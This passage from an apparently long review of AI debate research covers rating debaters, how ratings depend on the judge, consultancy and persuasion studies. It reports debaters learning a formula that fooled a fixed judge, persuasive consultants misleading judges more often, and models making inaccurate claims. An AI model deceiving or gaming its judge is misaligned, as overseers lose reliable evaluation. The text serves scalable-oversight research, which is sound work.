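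Khan and colleagues still used labels to choose the test's questions and pairs of answers. For a question that nobody has solved, a researcher would need another source of candidate answers, and both might be wrong. The judge would still have to choose one, so the debaters would still get ratings.

### What a single number assumes

Giving each debater one rating assumes that A's results against B and B's results against C predict A's results against C. Khan and colleagues' match results allow a rough test, because some groups of three debaters all played one another. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo using best-of-8 won 55.6% of its debates against the best-of-4 version, which won 57.9% against the best-of-2 version. These results predict that best-of-8 should beat best-of-2 in 63% of debates, and it won 61.7%. The same calculation predicts that best-of-4 should beat the plain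 version in 66% of debates, based on each one's results against best-of-2, and it won 62%. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. But these debaters are all versions of one model, and debaters with different styles would be a harder test.

The procedure also assumes that a debater is equally skilled on all questions, as Khan and colleagues note. A debater might be good at arguing about what happened in a story and poor at arguing about why a character did it. Its rating would then depend on the mix of questions. Kenton and colleagues found some sign of this. Their debaters' ratings were further apart on questions about a text hidden from the judge than on questions where the judge had the same material as the debaters.

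Finally, the judge has to apply the same standard throughout. A fixed version of a language model comes close to this. People may get better with practice. After initial training, Khan and colleagues stopped telling their human judges which verdicts were correct, partly to limit such learning. Even if a judge is perfectly consistent, the ratings apply only to that judge, since another may prefer different arguments.

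### How uncertain are the ratings?

Each debater in Khan and colleagues' tournament played four matches of 582 debates each. If the debates were independent, the margin of error on an even match would be about ±4 percentage points, or ±28 rating points. That is precise enough to separate GPT-4-Turbo from GPT-3.5-Turbo, but not the best debaters from one another. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 won 50.5% of its debates against the best-of-32 version, a lead of less than 4 rating points, yet the same judge's final ranking put best-of-32 first.

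The debates are not really independent, however. The judge read each of the 582 transcripts twice, but a second reading adds much less information than a new debate would. The 582 debates covered only 291 questions, and up to five questions could come from one story, so there may have been as few as 59 stories. A debater that misunderstands a story could do badly on several questions at once, which would make the true margin of error larger. Swapping answers makes it smaller. When one answer is much easier to defend, each debater tends to win once and lose once, so the average varies less than it would with 582 unrelated debates.

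Researchers usually estimate the combined effect by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their results, allowing repeats, then refit the ratings, and repeat the process many times. The spread of the fitted ratings gives a confidence interval. Khan and colleagues used 1,000 such samples and Kenton and colleagues used 500. Khan and colleagues don't specify whether they drew questions, debates or whole matches, and the choice affects the width of the interval. Drawing whole stories, keeping each story's questions and both assignments together, would account for most of the overlap described above.

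Adding more questions would not make up for debaters facing too few opponents. Only two of the 40 matches in Khan and colleagues' tournament set a version of GPT-4-Turbo against a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the rating gap between these models is inferred mostly from chains of matches through versions of Claude. If GPT-3.5-Turbo's style worked unusually well against Claude, its rating would be closer to GPT-4-Turbo's than it should be. Bootstrapping questions would not reveal this, because every sample would contain the same pairings. A better check would be to run a few extra matches between distant debaters, leave them out of the fit, and compare their results with its predictions.

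Fixing one debater's rating at zero also makes the error bars harder to interpret. Claude 2.1 has no error bar, but luck in its four matches shifts every other debater's rating. Two debaters can therefore have wide intervals relative to Claude 2.1 even when the difference between them is well established. To support a claim that one debater is stronger than another, a researcher should report an interval for the difference between their ratings, along with their win rate against each other if they have met.

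For trained debaters, these intervals describe only how precisely the researchers have rated one checkpoint. A second training run with the same method might produce a better or worse debater, as happened with the GuanDan program, and none of the intervals covers that uncertainty.

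## How much does a debater's rating depend on the judge?

A debater's rating changes when a different judge reads the same debates. Khan and colleagues tested this on their 20-debater tournament, which GPT-4-Turbo had judged. They gave the transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge. The arguments stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the judges.

### The same debates before three judges

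The judges mostly agreed on who won. Claude 2.1 picked the same winner as GPT-4-Turbo in 38 of the 40 matches, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 34. They disagreed more about the margins. On average, the winner of a match took 59.4% of the verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, 57.5% from Claude 2.1 and 55.1% from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table shows four of the matches, with the first debater's win rate and the rating lead it implies.

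| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 with critiques v. plain GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.5% (+323) | 78.7% (+227) | 70.5% (+151) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 v. GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | 81.9% (+262) | 74.7% (+188) | 69.6% (+144) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 v. Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 53.5% (+24) | 56.9% (+48) | 54.9% (+34) |
| Plain Claude 2.1 v. GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | 57.7% (+54) | 50.3% (+2) | 47.3% (−19) |

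Khan and colleagues concluded that stronger judges produce a wider spread of ratings because they can more easily tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-4-Turbo was also the most accurate of the three judges, whichever debaters it judged.

Random guessing by the judge would produce the narrower spread. If a judge guesses in a share g of debates and decides the rest as before, a win rate of w becomes (1 − g)w + g/2. With g at 0.44, the 86.5% in the first row falls to 70.4%, almost exactly the rate under GPT-3.5-Turbo. But guessing alone would shrink every lead without changing the order of the debaters, and the order did change. All three judges put the same three debaters at the top and the same four at the bottom. In between, Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 came fourth under GPT-4-Turbo, seventh under Claude 2.1 and eighth under GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 and critiques rose from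 eighth under GPT-4-Turbo to fifth under Claude 2.1 and fourth under GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Khan and colleagues think this is likely because GPT-4-Turbo was also the scoring model that chose among the candidate arguments in best-of-N, so those debaters used the arguments it had scored highest. Best-of-N raised ratings most when the scoring model and the judge were the same. Part of a debater's rating therefore reflects how well its tuning matches the judge. The tournament had no human judges, so it can't show how people would have ranked these debaters.

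### Do AI judges favour models like themselves?

Khan and colleagues found no clear sign across the whole tournament that judges favoured their own model, although the last row of the table shows that GPT-3.5-Turbo was the only judge to prefer the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater. GPT-4-Turbo ranked its own seven versions lower than the other two judges did, giving them an average rank of 5.7, compared with 4.7 from each of the others. Claude 2.1 also ranked its own seven versions lower than GPT-4-Turbo did.

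A 2024 replication of Kenton and colleagues' experiments gives some evidence that debater rankings do depend on the judge. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems, with supporting proofs, and had seven models argue for the right or wrong answer in single-turn debates. Every debater faced every other, and four models served as judges: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. Each judge produced a different ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger Llama 2 13B. Only the two GPT judges ranked the Llama 2 7B debater last.

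This is suggestive, but with seven debaters and about 100 problems, debaters ranked next to each other could easily swap positions by chance. It might also matter that, of the two experiments, only the story debates gave the judge quotations that software had checked. A weak judge of a mathematical proof has no such help and may rely more on whether the argument reads like something it would have written.

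This favouritism doesn't affect self-play, where both debaters are the same model. In cross-play, a researcher could choose a judge unrelated to any of the debaters, though that becomes harder as the tournament includes more model families. Averaging the ratings from several judges would reduce the favouritism but not remove it. Khan and colleagues published separate rankings from their three judges and a combined one.

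### Position, length and instructions

Khan and colleagues had good reason to make the judge read every transcript in both orders, because one version of GPT-4 they tried always chose answer A.

Reversing the order makes the rating fair to both debaters, but it doesn't recover the information lost to position bias. When a judge picks A in both readings, each debater gets one win, regardless of which is stronger. Suppose one debater would win 80% of its debates before an unbiased judge, a rating lead of 241 points. If position alone decides 40% of the debates, its win rate falls to 68% and its lead to 131 points. Of the judges Khan and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias, which probably explains part of why debaters' ratings were close together under that judge.

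The order of the arguments can bias a judge heavily. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, chose the correct statement 67.7% of the time when the argument for it came first and 27.3% of the time when it came second. The gap implies that Gemma sided with whichever argument came first in at least 40% of the debates. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap, 83.3% against 42.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect. In earlier experiments by members of the same team, where the debaters took turns instead of writing simultaneously, the bias favoured the second speaker. A researcher therefore can't measure the bias once and subtract it from every later result.

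The judge's confidence isn't a reliable way to tell which verdicts depended on position. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when its verdict changed with the order, but in a quarter of these cases it was still more than 98% confident.

AI judges also favour longer arguments. Khan and colleagues ran a small tournament in which they told GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and ratings rose with length. This preference had made some of their early results hard to interpret, because debaters that revised their drafts after criticism won more often, but their arguments also became much longer.

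To limit differences in length, the study asked debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. One argument could still be twice as long as another. GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to 100 words while other models varied more, and debaters that used critiques still tended to write more. A strict limit also changes the skill being tested, since it rewards debaters that can make their case briefly.

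A debater's rating also depends on the judge's instructions. Khan and colleagues found in early trials that their judge trusted quotations that had failed the software check as much as those that had passed. To test stricter instructions, they altered transcripts so that one side's genuine quotations appeared to have failed. This barely changed the judge's accuracy under the old instructions, but under the new ones accuracy rose when the altered quotations belonged to the side with the false answer and fell when they belonged to the side with the correct answer. A debater that invents quotations would therefore get a much better rating under the old instructions than under the new ones, even though the judge is the same model.

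### People and AI models judging the same topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses a wider range of judges, including 507 people and eight AI models. Its debates cover ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each topic has ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided the flights were not viable.

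Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. It had no source text hidden from the judges. The study shows how one debater's arguments fare before different judges, but it can't rank debaters because it tested only one.

The researchers recorded what each judge believed before the debate. Judges first chose between two general statements about the topic, for instance that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of judges who chose correctly and incorrectly. Judges then picked one of two more specific statements, read a debate about them, and picked again. Each judge saw only one debate.

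Among the 92 people in the basic version, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4% switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The next table compares these results with results from AI models that received no instructions about what to believe. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of a change at least this large if the debates had no effect. The last column uses the Elo formula to convert accuracy after the debate into the rating lead of the debater with the true statement over the copy of itself with the false one.

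| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | p | Lead of the true side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 | +53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 | +390 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 | +550 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 | +409 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 | +299 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 | +230 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 | +91 |
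| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 | +60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 | −17 |

The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy narrowly misses the usual significance cut-off of .05, so it is weaker evidence than the rise for GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell slightly further, from 84.4% to 76.6%, after it questioned a single consultant, so the problem may not be specific to debate. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4 is too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small models are too weak to evaluate its arguments. They call the explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. It also needs to account for the benefit to people, who were probably furthest behind the debater.

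Much of the variation in the last column comes from what the judges already believed. Gemini 3 Flash picked the true statement 93% of the time before reading any of the debate, so most of the 550-point lead existed before the debate began. Prior beliefs had a similar effect on human judges. Those who began with the correct general belief chose the true statement 70% of the time after the debate (up from 62%), and those who began with the false one chose it 44% of the time (up from 20%). The debater with the true statement was therefore rated 149 points ahead with the first group as judges and 39 points behind with the second. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the human figures are rough.

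The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a general belief that was either true or false. After the debates, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 99.5% of the time with the true belief and 5.6% of the time with the false one. In both cases, the debate moved it further towards its assigned belief. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the true statement 3.5% of the time before the debates and 20.2% after. Judges had to answer from the assigned perspective but also revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may measure how a model handles conflicting instructions more than how it changes its mind.

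A judge's prior knowledge also affects comparisons between debaters. If a judge knows every answer and ignores the arguments, the debater with the true answer always wins. Each debater then wins half the time after swapping sides, so all the ratings are equal. A judge that guesses at random produces the same ratings. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, no judge could know the answers to questions about the stories in advance, so stronger judges were those better at evaluating arguments, and their ratings were more spread out. On questions that a stronger judge can answer unaided, the ratings might be closer together.

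A wide spread in debaters' ratings doesn't prove that the judge is good. A judge that always chose the longer argument would give long-winded and concise debaters very different ratings.

To see how far the human result extends, the researchers also had 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then judge a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. Among people who judged the pair they had read about, the more confident were right more often: 74% of those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% overall. The researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them, and judging each one didn't require much multi-step reasoning, so harder questions might give different results.

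### Panels of judges

The researchers also tested whether several judges do better than one. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote as its verdict. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Discussion did little to improve accuracy. In groups where people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, though people became more confident. Among people who deliberated with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

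The researchers gave some judges on each AI panel a true general belief and the others a false one, with one group larger by a single judge, so average accuracy began near 50%. Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, and voting among seven raised it from 52.5% to 56.3%. Neither gain was significant. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

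Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the single-model panels, outnumbered judges gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had judges with assigned demographic profiles, so the variety of models may not fully explain the improvement.

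Using a panel of judges also changes the rating scale. If a debater has a 60% chance of persuading each of three judges, and their errors are independent, it wins the majority vote 64.8% of the time. Its rating lead grows from 70 points with one judge to 106 with the panel, although its arguments are no better. If the three judges are copies that always make the same errors, the lead stays at 70 and the panel is no more accurate than one judge.

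### Comparing ratings across judges and over time

These results imply that a rating describes a debater and a judge together, though none of the studies tested that claim separately. It explains how Claude 2.1 with critiques can lead plain GPT-3.5-Turbo by 323 points under one judge and 151 under another on identical transcripts, with neither figure being the true one. A full description of a rating would name the judge model and version, its instructions, the order and length rules, and the size of any panel.

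Ratings from different judges also have no common scale. Setting the same debater's rating to zero under each judge aligns only that debater's ratings. Multiplying one judge's ratings by a positive constant could correct for a difference in spread, but it can't change which debater is ahead, and plain Claude 2.1 leads the best-of-16 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo by 54 points under one judge and trails it by 19 under another.

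This dependence on the judge makes it hard to track debaters over several years. A chess program from ten years ago can still play today's programs under the same rules, so Stockfish's progress can be measured against Stockfish 14 for as long as somebody keeps a copy. Tracking debaters requires both a fixed opponent and a fixed judge, and the judge is often a commercial model that its developer can update or withdraw. After that, researchers can no longer test new debaters with the same judge.

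If a laboratory then switches to a stronger judge, the gap between its newest and oldest debaters might double, as it did in the first match in the table above, and look like sudden progress. The switch could also put the older debaters at a disadvantage, because the laboratory had tuned them to suit the old judge. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 dropped three or four places, probably for this reason.

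The laboratory can reduce the problem by saving its transcripts and having both judges rate the same debates before the old judge becomes unavailable. That would show how much of a change in the ratings comes from the judge, at least for existing debaters. A debater trained later against the new judge may exploit weaknesses that the old judge did not have, and the saved transcripts would contain no examples of that. The laboratory could also use a judge whose weights it can download and keep, but in the 2026 study, the order of the arguments affected the verdicts of downloadable models more than those of the other models.

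## Do more persuasive debaters help when only they have read the text?

If researchers know the correct answers, they can check whether judges learn more from higher-rated debaters. Most of these checks come from experiments where the debaters can read a story and the judge cannot. Two such experiments compared AI debaters' ratings with judge accuracy. Accuracy rose with rating in one and showed no strong relation to it in the other. A third experiment compared skilled human debaters with a weaker AI model, but did not rate them.

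### Debates between people

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* because they wanted the strongest available. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY. Judges could question the debaters and end the debate after any round.

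After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer. The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who reports 50% and stops at once scores −1, and one who is right and nearly certain scores close to zero. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer.

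Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Judges scored an average of −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so on average they would have scored better in consultancies by reporting 50% and stopping immediately.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of these debates and 80% of these consultancies, and they rated GPT-4 as worse than people at answering its opponent and presenting evidence. If people were the more skilled debaters, greater skill went with higher accuracy in debate and lower accuracy in consultancy. This is only suggestive, because the differences between the human and AI results were not statistically significant. The team also added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the project,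 so the mix of participants differed between conditions.

The consultancy results depended heavily on which answer the consultant had to defend. Human consultants with the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 had the wrong answer (87%) than when it had the correct one (74%). The researchers suggest that GPT-4's clumsy lies revealed when it was defending the wrong answer, while judges who caught no lie could not rule one out.

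Michael and colleagues then examined what caused the wrong verdicts, about 25 in each protocol. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. More skill should reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second. But more skill would also help a debater with the wrong answer, so these counts can't show how it would affect overall accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that a better debater might have found ways to defend false answers that their students missed.

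### Training the debater and the judge together

Anthropic's 2023 round robin was part of a project that trained AI debaters to be more persuasive and measured how judge accuracy changed. The debaters were versions of Claude 2, and each wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. They were trained on 1,586 QuALITY questions and tested on another 500.

In training, one model argued for both answers to each question, and the judge, another language model, scored each answer. The argument for the higher-scoring answer received a reward equal to the gap between the two scores, and the other argument received an equal penalty. The debater therefore learned to win by as wide a margin as possible, whether or not its answer was correct.

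In early runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned to defend wrong answers by conceding that the other answer might look right at first glance, then claiming that a closer look supported its own. The judge favoured this formula. The researchers solved the problem by training the judge alongside the debater to predict the correct answers, which requires labels for the training questions.

As training went on, the debaters' ratings rose and so did judge accuracy on the test questions.

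| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Judge that sees only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The arguments helped the untrained judge by about 6 percentage points and the trained judge by about 11. The difference shows that the judge improved with training, but not that better debaters helped it more, because both figures average over debaters of different strengths.

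To see how debaters affected accuracy, the researchers plotted it against debater rating separately for each version of the judge. They found no strong relation. They thought this was probably because the models had limited abilities, and did not treat it as strong evidence against debate.

The judge's accuracy fell sharply when one debater was rated much higher than the other. Suppose having the correct answer is worth 200 rating points. The judge is then right 76% of the time when the debaters are equally rated. If the debater with the correct answer is rated 200 points below its opponent, the two effects cancel and the judge is right half the time. At 400 points below, the judge is right only 24% of the time. The most heavily trained judge handled unequal debaters better than earlier versions did, but a large difference in strength still reduced its accuracy.

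### Separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers

Khan and colleagues measured how much the correct answer was worth by giving every debater in their tournament two extra ratings. Let C₁ be debater D₁'s rating when it defends correct answers, and I₂ be debater D₂'s rating when it defends incorrect ones. When D₁ has the correct answers, its predicted win rate against D₂ is

ω_C = 1 / (1 + 10^((I₂ − C₁)/400)).

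The 40 matches gave 80 such win rates, two per match. A debater's truth advantage is its correct rating minus its incorrect rating, or C − I.

Suppose X beats Y in 80% of debates when X has the correct answer, and Y beats X in 70% when Y has it. X's correct rating is then 241 points above Y's incorrect rating, and Y's correct rating is 147 points above X's incorrect rating. The two gaps add up to 388 points, which is the sum of X's and Y's truth advantages, so the average advantage is 194 points. We need their matches against other debaters to tell which of them has the larger advantage.

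In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when arguing for correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. For these stories and debaters, the overall rating therefore indicated how much the truth helped, without requiring labels. Khan and colleagues take this as evidence for the original debate proposal's assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

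A debater's truth advantage can grow even as it gets better at defending false answers. If its correct rating rises by 150 points and its incorrect rating by 100, its truth advantage grows by 50, but its false answers also win more often against the same opponent. The judge benefits only if the opponent improves as well.

### Accuracy when the debaters are equal

When a debater faces a copy of itself, the win rate of the side with the correct answer is the same thing as judge accuracy. Both sides share the same two ratings, so the formula becomes

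judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(C − I)/400)).

A truth advantage of zero gives 50% judge accuracy, and a larger advantage gives higher accuracy. If stronger debaters have larger truth advantages, judges should be more accurate when those debaters argue against copies of themselves.

Khan and colleagues tested this on 400 questions not used in the tournament. Judge accuracy rose strongly with the debaters' overall rating. It also rose when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates. The new questions ruled out quirks of the tournament's questions as the cause, but the debaters and the type of story were the same.

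The next table gives accuracy for their most heavily tuned debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16.

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate | Access to the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the AI judge's accuracy when guessing from the question alone and its accuracy when given the story. The 89% figure for people is an earlier result from the dataset's creators. Khan and colleagues expected readers to do at least that well on the more strictly chosen questions in their study.

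The human test used 21 judges and 47 questions. The advantage of debate over consultancy was clear when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and smaller when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not change their accuracy in debates. The 60% baseline came from a separate experiment with 24 questions, so the 28-point gain over it is approximate.

The researchers also had people judge two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. People were less accurate with these than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the ratings would suggest. But their accuracy was almost the same for both, even though the two were 139 points apart and GPT-4-Turbo was only 62 points above Claude 2.1. The researchers concluded that people and AI judges differ in what persuades them. This test used a different set of questions, and three debaters are too few to show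 how human accuracy changes with rating.

### Why better consultants mislead the judge more

In consultancy, Khan and colleagues found the opposite relation. As they used best-of-N to make consultants more persuasive, judge accuracy fell.

Suppose a consultant persuades the judge a share c of the time when it has the correct answer and a share i of the time when it has the incorrect one. Its persuasiveness is the average of the two, (c + i)/2. The judge is right when a consultant with the correct answer succeeds or one with the incorrect answer fails, so

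judge accuracy = (c + 1 − i) / 2.

If c is 90% and i is 40%, the consultant wins 65% of the time and the judge is right 75% of the time. If tuning then raises c to 95% and i to 65%, the consultant wins 80% of the time, but the judge is right only 65% of the time. If the consultant always won, the judge would be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

Accuracy falls whenever i rises faster than c, as it did in the experiment. Khan and colleagues think this happened because earlier training had made their models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones. Best-of-N therefore had more room to improve the arguments for incorrect answers, where it could also select deceptive ones.

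The debaters had the same training, yet their truth advantage grew with tuning, probably because they faced an opponent. A consultant can leave out the line that refutes its answer, but a debater's opponent has also read the story and gains by quoting that line. Of the consultancies that people misjudged, 74% went wrong because the judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant with the incorrect answer. In 67% of misjudged debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly, a mistake that a stronger debater should make less often.

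Taking a majority vote over several readings of the same transcript raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge by 4 percentage points in debate but lowered it slightly in consultancy. Repeated readings can cancel out a judge's random errors, but they can't supply evidence that the consultant left out.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Large experiments on political persuasion suggest that AI models can become more persuasive while their claims become less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain. They measured persuasion by comparing people's agreement with a position, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of a control group. The political questions had no correct answers, so the researchers could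 not measure judge accuracy. Instead, they checked the models' factual claims using a language model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

Providing facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. About 81% of all claims were rated as accurate, but the share fell when some of the most persuasive models used this strategy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated as accurate with this strategy, compared with 78% under other instructions.

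One of the team's methods closely resembles best-of-N. At each turn, the model generated at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. In open-weight models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but did not reliably make them more persuasive.

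The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Across the whole experiment, inaccurate claims added nothing to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues think inaccuracy is more likely a by-product, perhaps of producing so many claims. Among models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

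The number of claims also mattered in a later comparison with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Coaching the debaters with transcripts and practice against the AI left a gap of 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. In the first study, which didn't have those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54.

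These conversations are closest to consultancy, since nobody argued the other side. The debate experiments gave both sides the same length limit, so a debater could not win just by making many more claims than its opponent. The people in the political experiments also had no software to check quotations. These differences could explain why selecting for persuasion led to more claims and a slightly smaller share of accurate ones in the political conversations, while tuned debaters in Khan and colleagues' debates used more genuine quotations.

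But quotation checking can't be the whole explanation, and having an opponent seems to matter too. The consultants in that experiment, who argued without an opponent, had the same software and still misled judges more as they became more persuasive.

Opponents may also help when judges start with opinions, which the story experiments avoided. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI models. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultants often strengthened people's existing beliefs when they argued for the same side, and met resistance when they argued for the other. These accuracy figures compare debate with consultancy and don't show whether a more persuasive debater would have helped.

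### Why did the two experiments disagree?

The Anthropic researchers and Khan et al. both used QuALITY, hid the text from the judge and checked quotations. Only Khan et al. found that judge accuracy rose clearly with debater rating.

One possible reason is how the debaters were made persuasive. Anthropic used reinforcement learning, which can teach a debater habits it would rarely show otherwise, such as the "first glance" formula. Best-of-N only selects from arguments the model already produces. But Anthropic's debaters also included best-of-N versions, and their ratings rose without a clear gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning might still have weakened the link between ratings and accuracy, but using best-of-N evidently doesn't guarantee that link.

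The number of rounds also differed. Anthropic's debaters wrote one argument each and never saw their opponent's, so they couldn't expose a misleading quotation. Khan and colleagues allowed three rounds. But when they varied the number, AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after that. So replies don't seem to explain the high accuracy. This test used only their strongest debater, so it doesn't show whether extra rounds widen the difference between strong and weak debaters.

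The range of debaters may matter more. Khan and colleagues used four models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo, and the choice of model affected ratings more than any tuning did. A more capable model is probably better at both finding the right passage and arguing from it, which would raise both its rating and judge accuracy. Anthropic used a single model, so its debaters probably differed less in reading ability. But judge accuracy also rose with best-of-N in Khan and colleagues' experiments with Claude 2.1 alone and with GPT-4-Turbo alone, so differences between models don't explain everything.

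Anthropic's questions were also easier to guess. Its judge was right 67% of the time without reading any arguments, compared with 48% for Khan and colleagues' AI judge. When a judge can guess many answers, fewer verdicts depend on the debaters, so a benefit from better arguments is harder to detect. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. The range of debaters and the choice of questions seem more likely to explain it than the number of rounds.

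### Checked quotations and models inclined to honesty

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which debaters can show the judge verified evidence. To test how much that evidence mattered, they ran debates with quotations only, arguments only, or both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. Verified quotations thus helped the side with the correct answer, and the debaters' own arguments helped the other side. The comparison used one strong debater, so it doesn't show whether accuracy would still rise with debater rating if the judge had no verified quotations.

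The relation between debater rating and judge accuracy also depended on which model selected arguments for best-of-N. Khan and colleagues kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but replaced the scoring model with GPT-4-Base, a version not trained to be a helpful assistant. Judge accuracy fell, and its relation to debater rating weakened. They assumed that each debater's rating stayed the same, but the new scoring model could have changed how persuasive the debater was, so outdated ratings may partly explain the weaker relation.

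Their other main reservation is that the models' honesty training made them reluctant to defend false answers. Outright concessions probably don't explain why accuracy rose with rating, because they raise accuracy but lower the debater's rating. But honesty training could weaken a strong model's arguments for false answers in less obvious ways, giving it a larger advantage when arguing for the truth than a model willing to deceive would have. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with such a deceptive model.

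The human debates are somewhat reassuring, since the students had no such training and their judges were still right 84% of the time. That accuracy corresponds to a truth advantage of about 288 points between equally skilled debaters. But the students may have been better at arguing for the truth than at lying, and debaters with more practice at deception might reduce this advantage.

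## Does the result hold when debaters reason better instead of knowing more?

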